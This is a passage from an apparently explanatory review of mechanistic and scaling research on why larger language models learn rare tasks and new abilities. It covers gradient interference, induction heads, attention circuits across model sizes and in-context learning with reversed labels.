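where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, the neuron keeps 82 per cent of the angle after 10 common examples, 13 per cent after 100, and practically nothing after 1,000. When the next rare example arrives, the neuron has to start again. With a second neuron, each can specialise in one task.

In a wider network, whether the rare feature survives depends on the least useful common feature that the network has stored. Turning that stored direction towards the rare feature by an angle θ changes the average loss by

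(utility of the stored feature − utility of the rare feature) × sin²θ

In the worked example, a network with a width of 3 would have to replace a feature worth 0.102 with one worth 0.08 to learn the rare feature. This would raise the loss, so further training would reverse the change. A network with a width of 4 has a direction that the common task does not need, and turning it towards the rare feature lowers the loss.

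Huang and colleagues also prove that the combined update from the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of the loss remaining on them, so it becomes small once the network has solved them almost completely. Wide networks can reach this point, after which the common tasks barely interfere with what else the network learns.

One experiment tested the role of forgetting by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then putting many examples of it into one batch. The total number of rare examples was the same for every gap. In narrow networks, the representation of the rare task improved after each of these batches and then faded almost to nothing before the next one. Wide networks kept enough of the improvement to build on it. With longer gaps, networks of every width retained less of the rare task at the end of training, but the loss was much greater in narrow networks.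 Longer gaps hardly affected the frequent tasks.

The optimiser limits very large updates, so a model may learn less from one batch full of rare examples than from the same examples spread over many batches. This could explain part of the harm from long gaps, but it can't explain why the representation faded between batches, which is the more direct evidence of forgetting.

### The test in language models

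Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models of five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks unlikely to occur in that text. They assigned a different number from 0 to 99 to each of 100 random tokens, such as "address" and "zebrafish", but never showed the model the numbers. In the comparison task, the model received two of these tokens and had to predict a third that showed whether the first token's number was smaller than the second's. In modular addition, it had to predict the token for the sum of the two numbers, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 99.

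Each task had 10,000 possible pairs. Half appeared in training and half in the test, so a model could not pass by memorizing pairs. Task frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10^−3 down to 2.4 × 10^−8. For the comparison task, a frequency of 2.4 × 10^−7 meant one example per batch, so each training pair appeared about ten times in the whole run.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones and did better on the unseen pairs. In modular addition, only the larger models learned the general rule, and only when the task was frequent enough. They learned it by grokking, meaning they first memorized the training examples and only later answered new ones correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorizing helps with rare tasks because a model that retains single examples for longer can combine them into a rule.

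Task frequency also affected whether larger models outperformed smaller ones with the same loss on ordinary text. When the comparison task made up at least 2.4 × 10^−6 of the data, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve of task performance against loss, which fits the equal-loss results of Xia and Du and their colleagues. At a tenth of that frequency, the larger models did better on the task at the same overall loss, and the smaller ones stopped improving one after another.

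The researchers also looked for the solutions inside the models. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the residual stream after the first layer that ordered the 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as it should in 96 per cent of cases. For modular addition, they looked for Fourier modes, which are wave patterns that place the numbers around a circle so that adding becomes a rotation. Both kinds of feature were clearer in larger models and in models that saw the task more often, and were associated with high accuracy on the test pairs.

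The forgetting experiment gave results similar to those from the experiment with simple networks. When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, the models learned the comparison task less well, although the total number of examples was the same. The larger models forgot less between insertions.

Finally, they measured interference in the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. They calculated the update direction that would most improve performance on the task, then compared it with the updates from the training batches using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

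| Model | Full batch, when it contained the task | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | Fluctuated widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |

In the largest of these three models, batches containing the task pushed the neurons towards a solution, and ordinary text barely moved them along that direction. In the smallest, ordinary text moved the neurons randomly along the same direction, which drowned out the signal from the task.

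This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the insertion experiment. A positive similarity means that an update helps with the task, so an average of 0.10 is not a sign that ordinary text undid what the smallest model had learned. Part of the difference also comes from vector length alone. Two random vectors with 192 entries, the length of the smallest model's internal vectors, typically have a similarity of about 0.07, positive or negative, compared with about 0.02 for vectors with 2,048 entries, as in the billion-parameter model. Chance overlap would therefore shrink somewhat in any wider network. This is compatible with the theory that larger models have more room to keep tasks apart, but it does not show that the overlap caused the smallest model to fail.

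### Limits and rival explanations

The artificial tasks have only three tokens and always look the same, whereas natural tasks vary in wording and often share parts with more common tasks. A model that has learned ordinary arithmetic might need only a few examples to learn a rare kind of calculation. The theory leaves out such overlap, because no two tasks in the simple networks had a feature in common. It may therefore describe arbitrary facts, which a model has to store one by one, better than skills that build on other skills.

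The largest model Huang and colleagues tested had under 5 billion parameters. They also did not test models trained for far longer than usual, so a small language model that stopped improving within 50,000 steps might still have learned the task later. The million-step runs with simple networks and the long training runs by Gu and colleagues make this less likely, but neither set of runs used the same task. The OLMo models differed mainly in width, so the experiment shows little about the effect of adding layers.

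Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several that may all be partly right. Another is that larger models are more sample-efficient, learning more from each example. This alone may explain the results on the comparison task at higher frequencies, where all the models followed the same curve. Huang and colleagues also mention earlier work by Edelman and colleagues, in which wider networks were more likely to start with features that happened to suit the task. Such a network needs fewer examples, which matters most when examples are rare. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another account, from a team at MIT, which links scaling laws to how models store more concepts than their internal vectors have dimensions.

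The other alternative that Huang and colleagues grant is expressive power, or what a network could compute with the best possible parameters. Shallow models provably cannot compute some functions, however long they train. Raising a task's frequency helps tell the explanations apart. If a small model then learns the task, it could express the solution all along. The 70-million-parameter model learned the biographies once they made up more than 30 per cent of its training data. If the model still fails, as the smaller OLMo models did with modular addition even at the highest frequency, the cause could be expressive power, too little training, or interference from the rest of the text. Training the same model on that task alone would remove the interference.

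## Attention heads and circuits that appear with an ability

The clearest limit on what a network can express is that a one-layer transformer is very bad at copying from its context, while a two-layer transformer can copy using a small circuit that researchers understand well. Researchers have removed this circuit from trained models and changed the architecture so that it forms earlier. The evidence for this circuit is stronger than the evidence for most claims about heads in larger models.

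### How an induction head completes a pattern

If a token A was followed by a token B earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies such heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. The model can't predict random tokens from common word combinations. During the repeat, a head qualifies if it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes that token more probable.

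A head computes its attention weights by comparing vectors. The current position has a query, every position up to it has a key, and a position gets a large weight if its key matches the query. A third vector, the value, holds what the head copies from a position. An induction head has to attend to B, but the token B by itself gives no sign that A came before it. A head in an earlier layer adds this information, so the circuit works in three steps:

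1. The earlier head copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The vector at B now records that the previous token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was A. The key at B fits, so B gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the current position, which raises the probability of B.

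A head in the first layer could find the earlier A, but the vector there contains nothing about the token that followed, because each position in these models receives information only from itself and earlier positions. GPT-2 also seems to have a second version of the circuit, in which one head passes on the position of the earlier A and a later head attends to the position right after it. This version also needs two layers.

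### The proof for one-layer models

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can complete such patterns in a text of n tokens only if

h × m × p ≥ c × n

Here h is the number of attention heads, m is the length of the internal vectors, p is the number of bits of precision, and c is a constant. With two layers, h and m can stay the same as the text gets longer, and p only needs to grow with the logarithm of n.

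The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name her i-th bit. She does not know i, so her message must contain at least k bits of information.

The players can turn this game into a pattern to complete. Suppose that Alice has the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob has the number 3. They write the sequence

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

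in which the bold tokens are Alice's. Bob puts a question mark before her third bit and a zero before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The earlier question mark came before a 1, so the right completion is 1, which is Alice's third bit.

If a one-layer transformer could always complete the pattern, Alice and Bob could use it to win the game. A head's output is a weighted average of the values at all positions. With one layer, the key and value at each position depend only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Alice can therefore compute the weighted average over her own tokens and their total weight, and send Bob these results. Bob adds the contribution from his own tokens and finishes the calculation. Alice's message needs about m numbers for each head, or some constant times h × m × p bits in total. That total must be at least k, which is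 about half of n.

The argument fails with a second layer because, after the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions may contain information about Bob's tokens, so she can no longer do her part of the calculation alone.

The theorem describes how the required size grows with the length of the text, but it only weakly restricts models of realistic width. The one-layer model that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and contexts of 8,192 tokens. With 16 bits of precision, h × m × p is about 147,000, so the theorem does not rule out a solution. The model still formed no induction heads, so training evidently fails to find solutions that the theorem allows. Sanford and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer models on the task.

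This limit comes from depth, and parameter count matters only indirectly. A very wide one-layer model can have more parameters than a narrow two-layer model and still be worse at copying. Even the smallest Pythia model has several layers, so the theorem cannot explain why some small Pythia models fail to copy.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) mentions a similar limit for one-layer models that have to recognise correctly nested brackets. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) makes the copying task harder by chaining several lookups. The sequence *b a e b c a b e b d e a* ends in *a*, and the previous *a* was followed by *b*, so the ordinary answer is *b*. With two hops, the model has to go from that *b* to the previous *b* and predict the letter that followed it, which is *c*. According to Sanford and colleagues, the number of layers needed grows at least as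 fast as the logarithm of the number of hops, if an unproven conjecture about parallel computing is true. Larger models usually have more layers, so depth alone could separate them from smaller ones on a task that chains many lookups.

### What changes when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, or how much a model's predictions improve with more context, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. At first, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference grew to about 0.4, and induction heads formed over the same period. Neither change happened in the one-layer models.

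The improvement was mostly on repeated text. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". An induction head would produce both effects.

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. For example, the models might be learning to combine layers in general, which would help with many things besides induction. To test this, Olsson and colleagues made each key a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

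new key at position j = w × (key at j) + (1 − w) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own w. The key at B can now include information about A without an earlier head copying it there. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The change adds one parameter per head, so 12 extra parameters removed most of the difference between one-layer and two-layer models. This is unusually clear evidence that the gap depends on one missing operation.

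In small trained models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The results for small models with MLPs were similar but harder to interpret, and the largest models were not tested this way.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills this gap. On artificial token sequences, switching off all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect on any of the models. The largest model may have a second way to do part of the task, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

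Induction heads do not explain why a model with 13 billion parameters predicts text better than one with 13 million, since both have them. After the heads formed, loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th in every model with more than one layer. The larger models predicted better throughout the text, and most of their lead appeared within the first ten tokens, where there is very little to copy. Olsson and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the world may be part of the reason. They also point out that an equal reduction is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so the larger models may still be using context better.

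Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One attended to the matching word in another language when the model translated a sentence. Another worked on lists of lines such as "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a colour or a month and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. A head that ignored the type would have given them about 25 per cent. These are selected examples, and Olsson and colleagues did not check whether small models have similar heads.

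### Finding the moment a model learns

Olsson and colleagues had one training run for each model, so they could not measure how much the timing depends on luck. Baherwani and colleagues could measure this because they had ten runs per model size. They counted a skill as learned if the model's top guess was right on one test prompt, then searched each run for the first checkpoint with the skill. They assumed that a model keeps a skill once learned, which held when they checked. They could therefore test a checkpoint in the middle of training, discard the half that could not contain the change, and repeat. About eight tests are enough to search a run's 154 checkpoints.

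The tasks were copying a sequence of numbers, completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. In indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, and they learned them in more of their runs. The probability of the right answer usually stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because probability is continuous, the jump is not an artefact of scoring answers only as right or wrong.

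To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the checkpoints just before and after the jump. They inserted the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one, one head at a time, leaving the earlier checkpoint's values and parameters unchanged. They then inserted the patterns of the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the right answer, all together, and this recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Using fewer heads recovered less, so the skill does not depend on a single head.

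Some of the changes were easy to interpret. On the copying task, one head went from nearly uniform attention to attending to the previous token, and another began to attend to the token that should be copied. On the sentence about John and Mary, a head that used to give much of its attention to "John" shifted most of it to "Mary".

This last case also shows a weakness of the method. The inserted patterns come from a model that has already solved the problem, so they can contain the answer. An earlier checkpoint that receives a pattern attending to "Mary" only has to copy the name. The experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint could use the right pattern, but the change that produced the pattern may have happened in other components, including MLPs in earlier layers.

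Baherwani and colleagues also used the same prompt to choose the heads and measure their combined effect, which probably makes the effect look too large. They partly address this by repeating the ranking on several copying prompts with 410-million-parameter models. On average, the top 16 heads for two prompts had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in either set), compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen heads. In one run, the overlap was only 1.4 times chance. Inserting the patterns of 16 random heads would be a useful control.

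Many of the heads with the largest effects were turning into attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token of the text. Baherwani and colleagues left these out of the ranking to concentrate on patterns they could interpret. Attention sinks may therefore be part of what changes when a model learns a skill, even though the explanation does not include them.

### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

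In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what the right attention pattern is. Baherwani and colleagues therefore created two artificial tasks in which they did.

In the first, a model reads S random bits and must produce S more. Each new bit depends on whether the sum of s particular earlier bits is odd or even, so a head must attend to the right s positions. A one-layer model learned every version with S = 8. With S = 16, it struggled when about half the positions mattered. With S = 32, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on one position or on all of them. The number of possible choices explains much of this, since there are 70 ways to choose 4 positions out of 8 but about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

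The second task uses rows of coloured cells. Each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above, according to one of 256 rules that the model has to infer from the preceding rows. The three cells are always adjacent, so only the length of the text makes the pattern hard to find. A four-layer model learned the task with short rows, took much longer as the rows grew, and made no progress in 10,000 steps when each row had 512 cells.

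The hard part of these tasks was learning where to attend. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the right positions, the models began to improve on the coloured cells after about 100 steps, whatever the length of the rows. The models also learned versions of the bit task on which they had made almost no progress before.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a similar effect of length on induction heads. In a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time. This matters because Baherwani and colleagues had warned that their results might not apply to attention patterns that depend on content. An induction head has to find a position by its content, while the right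 position in the two artificial tasks depends only on its place in the sequence.

### From checkpoints to model sizes

Inserting attention patterns from a later checkpoint into the same model about 2 billion training tokens earlier does not directly show why one size of model learns a skill and another does not. The two checkpoints have almost the same parameters, so the values and MLPs in the earlier one are nearly ready to use the new patterns. A 14-million-parameter model that never learns to copy may lack much more than the right patterns.

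The same experiment between models of different sizes would be hard to interpret. An attention pattern on a given prompt has the same dimensions in every model, so one could insert a pattern from a large model into a small one. A success would be informative, but a failure would be weak evidence because the two models' heads do not correspond, and the chosen head in the small model might not copy anything useful from the position it now attends to.

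Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn patterns sooner because they have more heads, each of which can find the right pattern independently. If each head had a 1 per cent chance of finding it during training, a model with 25 heads would succeed in 22 per cent of runs, and one with 400 heads in 98 per cent. This would explain why small models succeed in some runs and larger ones in nearly all. It also fits the two clusters of runs that Zhao and colleagues found.

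The artificial tasks support this idea. More heads lowered the final loss on both tasks, and a one-layer model with 128 heads, each using a single-number vector, learned the bit task quickly. But heads this small were slow to learn the coloured-cell task, apparently because each head there also has to carry information about the rule. Adding layers made the bit task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers could not learn it in 10,000 steps. So a larger model is not always better at finding a pattern, even in experiments that support this explanation.

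The Pythia models differ in layers, width and learning rate as well as the number of heads, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of heads. An experiment on ordinary text would have to vary the number of heads while keeping width and depth constant. Training data matter too, since in four runs of a 160-million-parameter model, training briefly on artificial sequences first tended to make some skills appear earlier. The gradient interference that Huang and colleagues describe could also play a part, since a small model might find the right pattern and then lose it.

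### Heads that choose the answer letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) started from a task that only a large model could do. They tested three Chinchilla models on MMLU, where guessing would give 25 per cent, scoring them first by the letter of the chosen answer and then by its text.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
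| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the material but could not use it to choose the letter of the correct answer. An artificial test confirmed this by having models choose which of four options contained a given string of characters. The test required no knowledge, but only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller models had learned that the answer should be A, B, C or D, but they divided their probability evenly between the four letters because they could not identify the correct one.

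This is an example of the task demands that Hu and Frank studied, but it accounts for only part of the gap on MMLU. The largest model was still 33 points ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one when both were scored by text.

Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the components in the largest model that determine the answer letter. They calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter compared with the average score of the four letters. Of about 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of these 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

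The heads appear to work in sequence. Some attend to the text of the correct option and bring information about it to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its probability, and later heads seem to amplify the result. Each letter comes before the text of its option, so its vector cannot carry information about that text. The model therefore probably identifies the correct option before it retrieves the letter. Lieberum and colleagues tested only some of these connections.

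Some of the 32 heads instead attend about equally to all four letters, and others nearly always attend to the same one. A head that always attends to B cannot answer questions alone, although a group of such heads might do so together. A large model's success can therefore depend on both general and very specific components.

### How far the explanation generalised

Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the correct-letter heads represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item". They could reduce each head's queries and keys to three numbers without harming performance. Three numbers are enough to distinguish four options, because four points always fit into three dimensions once their average is removed. The result still shows that the heads need little information beyond which of the four options is right.

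The heads seem to combine an option's place in the list with something specific to the usual letters, A, B, C and D. If they represented only the place, the three numbers should work with any labels. But when random capital letters replaced the usual ones, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the whole model did badly and the heads barely attended to the labels. Removing the introduction to the question or changing the separators between options made no significant difference.

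The circuit analysis covers only the 70-billion-parameter model, so it does not show what the smaller ones lack. They might have no correct-letter heads, or they might have them but lack the information those heads need. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, and they doubt the task is inherently difficult. As Wei and colleagues report, the largest Chinchilla model was also trained on far more text than the 7-billion-parameter one, so its size may not be the main reason it has the ability.

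A model that fails a task may still have the attention heads for it. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why a model can do a task with some prompts but not others. They converted the outputs of attention heads directly into words and found heads that describe the task. For example, when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has to name the opposite of "push", one of these heads produces words like "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73 per cent of the heads for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples.

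The heads were also present when the model failed, but their outputs were usually weaker. Yang and colleagues replaced these outputs with a strengthened average of the heads' outputs on successful prompts, which corrected some of the wrong answers. A small model could also have the right heads but fail because their outputs are too weak. Researchers could test this by strengthening the outputs of the candidate heads in the small model before concluding that only the large one has them.

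### Do circuits stay the same across sizes?

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared the circuits of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and ran some further tests on models of up to 12 billion. Their four tasks were completing the sentence about John and Mary, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, making a verb agree with its subject, and giving a war an end year later than its start year.

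At each checkpoint, they estimated how much every connection between components mattered for the task. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all the other connections carried values from an altered prompt. Finally, they scored the heads in this circuit for functions known from earlier work, including induction, copying the right name, and continuing a series such as the days of the week.

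Attention heads with the same functions appeared at most model sizes and at similar points in training. Induction heads usually formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-copying heads usually formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Later in training, individual heads sometimes lost their function and others took it over, but the overall method for the task stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

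This seems to conflict with the finding of Baherwani and colleagues that larger models learn earlier, but the two studies cover different sizes. Tigges and colleagues found that more parameters stopped speeding up learning beyond about 70 million for the pronoun task and 160 million for the task about years. On the sentence about John and Mary, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at about the same rate as the one with 160 million. Baherwani and colleagues tested models with at most 410 million parameters, so most of those models are in the range where size still helps. Tigges and colleagues also had only one run per size, and the largest Pythia models train with smaller learning steps, which could explain why they were slower.

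Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models can do, which is a more important limitation for explaining gaps between model sizes. By the end of training, every size except the smallest performed about equally well. Their results are good evidence that models of different sizes solve easy tasks in similar ways, but the results cannot show what larger models add on tasks that smaller ones fail. Scoring heads for known functions also makes it easier to find similarities than to discover a function that only large models have.

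The same type of attention head can have different effects in different models. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2, they made the model worse at completing the sentence about John and Mary by suppressing the correct name, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing "John", which appears twice in the sentence.

*Architecture, Not Scale*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes more of the difference between circuits to the type of attention than to model size. It compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, where each head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share them. The circuits for name identification, induction and recalling facts involved fewer components and were more stable in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia.

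The two families differ in much more than attention, including their training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. Sharing keys and values could also make a circuit look more concentrated than it is, because changing one set affects every head in the group. A fairer test would compare two models trained with the same data and settings but different types of attention.

The comparison within Qwen2.5 is more relevant to size. Above a certain size, the circuit for recalling facts changed abruptly and came to depend on a single bottleneck. If the result holds up, a mechanism found in a small model might not explain how a larger one recalls the same fact. The comparison needs to be repeated with several seeds.

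### Comparing features instead of heads

Attention heads are awkward to compare across models, because models have different numbers of them and one function may be spread over many. A researcher could instead train a sparse autoencoder on each model and look for features that only the larger model has, such as one that represents mentions of a particular subject. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

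A feature may seem to be missing only because the autoencoder did not find it. Tjuatja and Neubig found inactive features and differences between seeds, and Barez and colleagues list another known problem, that one autoencoder may split a concept into several features where another uses one. A larger model has longer internal vectors and may need a larger autoencoder, which can change how concepts are split even if the smaller model represents the same ones.

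A comparison of autoencoder features across model sizes needs at least two baselines: the share of features that fail to match between two autoencoders trained on the same model, and the share that fail to match between two models of the same size trained with different seeds. If these shares are 30 and 40 per cent, finding that 45 per cent of features have no match between a small and a large model would be weak evidence of a difference due to size. A simple probe could also check the smaller model for the missing concept, since the concept may be there even if no single feature represents it.

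## Tasks that larger models solve differently or do worse on

A gap in score shows that the smaller model fails more often, but not how it fails. It may be guessing, misreading the format or solving half of the problem. A test is more informative if it contains two sources of information that lead to different answers, because the model's answer then shows which source it relied on. For example, a prompt might label several cheerful film reviews "negative" and several angry ones "positive", then ask for the label of another cheerful review. A model that relies on the meaning of the words will answer "positive", and one that relies on the examples will answer "negative". If small models consistently answer "positive" and large ones "negative", they differ in method as well as skill.

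### Examples with reversed labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on six tasks with two labels each, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. The researchers reversed a growing share of the example labels, from none to all, but kept scoring the answers by the original labels. With all labels reversed, a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0 per cent, one that guessed at random would score about 50 per cent, and one that ignored the examples would keep its usual score.

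With reversed labels, the small models mostly stayed at or above 50 per cent, while text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. PaLM models scored as low as 31 per cent. The GPT-3 models fell to chance but no further, even at 175 billion parameters. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore class all the GPT-3 models as "small", which makes their conclusion that only large models can follow reversed labels partly true by definition. The three PaLM models are better evidence that size matters, because they share their training data and procedure.

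A second experiment replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and did well only at 540 billion.

Training also affects how models use labels. The instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM did 9.6 percentage points better with meaningless labels than the original, but no instruction-tuned PaLM followed reversed labels often enough to score below chance against the correct ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, although none of the training examples had reversed labels.

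### A theory based on noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, propose that larger models use more features of the examples, including unhelpful ones. They analyse a one-layer attention model that learns from M examples to predict a number. Its size is the number r of independent input directions it can use, and the best model of each size keeps the r directions with the most variance. If those directions already contain everything relevant to the task, a larger model that uses r′ directions has an additional error of about

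(r′ − r) × (S + σ²) / M

where S is the strength of the signal and σ² is the variance of random errors in the labels. With 16 examples and S and σ² both equal to 1, going from 4 to 12 directions adds an error of 1. Every extra direction lets more of the chance variation in the examples into the prediction.

They find something similar in a two-layer model whose size is measured by its number of attention heads. If 4 of 64 features are important, a model just large enough to cover those four picks up 3/7 as much noise as one that covers all 64.

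Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones lost more accuracy as the share of reversed labels grew. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to an example, the final layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model's final layer attended to both.

The theory reasonably explains why larger models are easier to distract, but it does not explain what happens when every label is reversed. Random errors push a model towards guessing, which would score about 50 per cent, but text-davinci-002 scored far below that. In the one-layer model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the example labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction at every size. The experiment also depends on the examples competing with what the labels meant in pretraining, and the theory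 gives the labels no such meaning.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Small models still have trouble with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight reversed examples, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 90 per cent to 47 and 48 per cent on two sentiment datasets. The paper's main evidence that small models cannot relearn labels is an "override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. Accuracy, a more useful measure, fell by only 5 to 10 points with one example and by more than 40 with eight, so the models may not have had enough examples to go below chance.

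There is also evidence against a minimum size in the billions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on tasks about understanding a text. But *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones. The result evidently depends on the task and the model family.

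Accuracy near 50 per cent is hard to interpret, because it could come from guessing or from a conflict between the examples and the meaning of the labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated these by measuring probabilities in four Qwen3 models without instruction tuning. Each prompt had twelve examples, labelled once with fitting words, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the same words swapped. The margin is the log probability of the label that the examples call for, minus that of the other label. From the two margins, they calculated

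pull of the examples = (normal margin + swapped margin) / 2

pull of word meaning = (normal margin − swapped margin) / 2

| Parameters | Normal margin | Swapped margin | Pull of the examples | Pull of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

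In the smallest model, the swapped examples affected the answer about as strongly as the meaning of the words did, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The effect of meaning more than doubled with model size, but the effect of the examples grew faster, so the largest model followed the swapped labels. A swapped margin of 1.05 makes the label from the examples about 2.9 times as probable as the other one.

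In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning multiplied the influence of both word meaning and the examples by about 2.5, leaving their ratio almost unchanged. This differs somewhat from the PaLM results, where instruction tuning seemed to strengthen reliance on word meaning more than learning from examples.

Sometimes a model should not follow the examples in its prompt. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of a false scientific or mathematical rule, with hints that it was, for instance, somebody's personal theory. They then asked a question that the true and false rules answer differently. Among answers that matched either rule, the share matching the true one fell from 27.6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 24.1 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. Over the same range, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples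 rose from 45 to 72 per cent.

That decline is small, and even the smallest model usually followed the false rule. Newer, stronger models varied widely, from 13.6 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they differ in too many other ways to show an effect of size. Recent models still tend to follow examples that contradict their prior knowledge, and some much smaller than PaLM can do so. It is less clear that this tendency keeps growing with size.

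### Two-step questions answered without writing out the steps

Large and small models can also differ in how much of a problem they solve internally. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts. Models usually do better on such questions when they can write out the bridge entity first. Otherwise, they have to complete both steps internally before answering.

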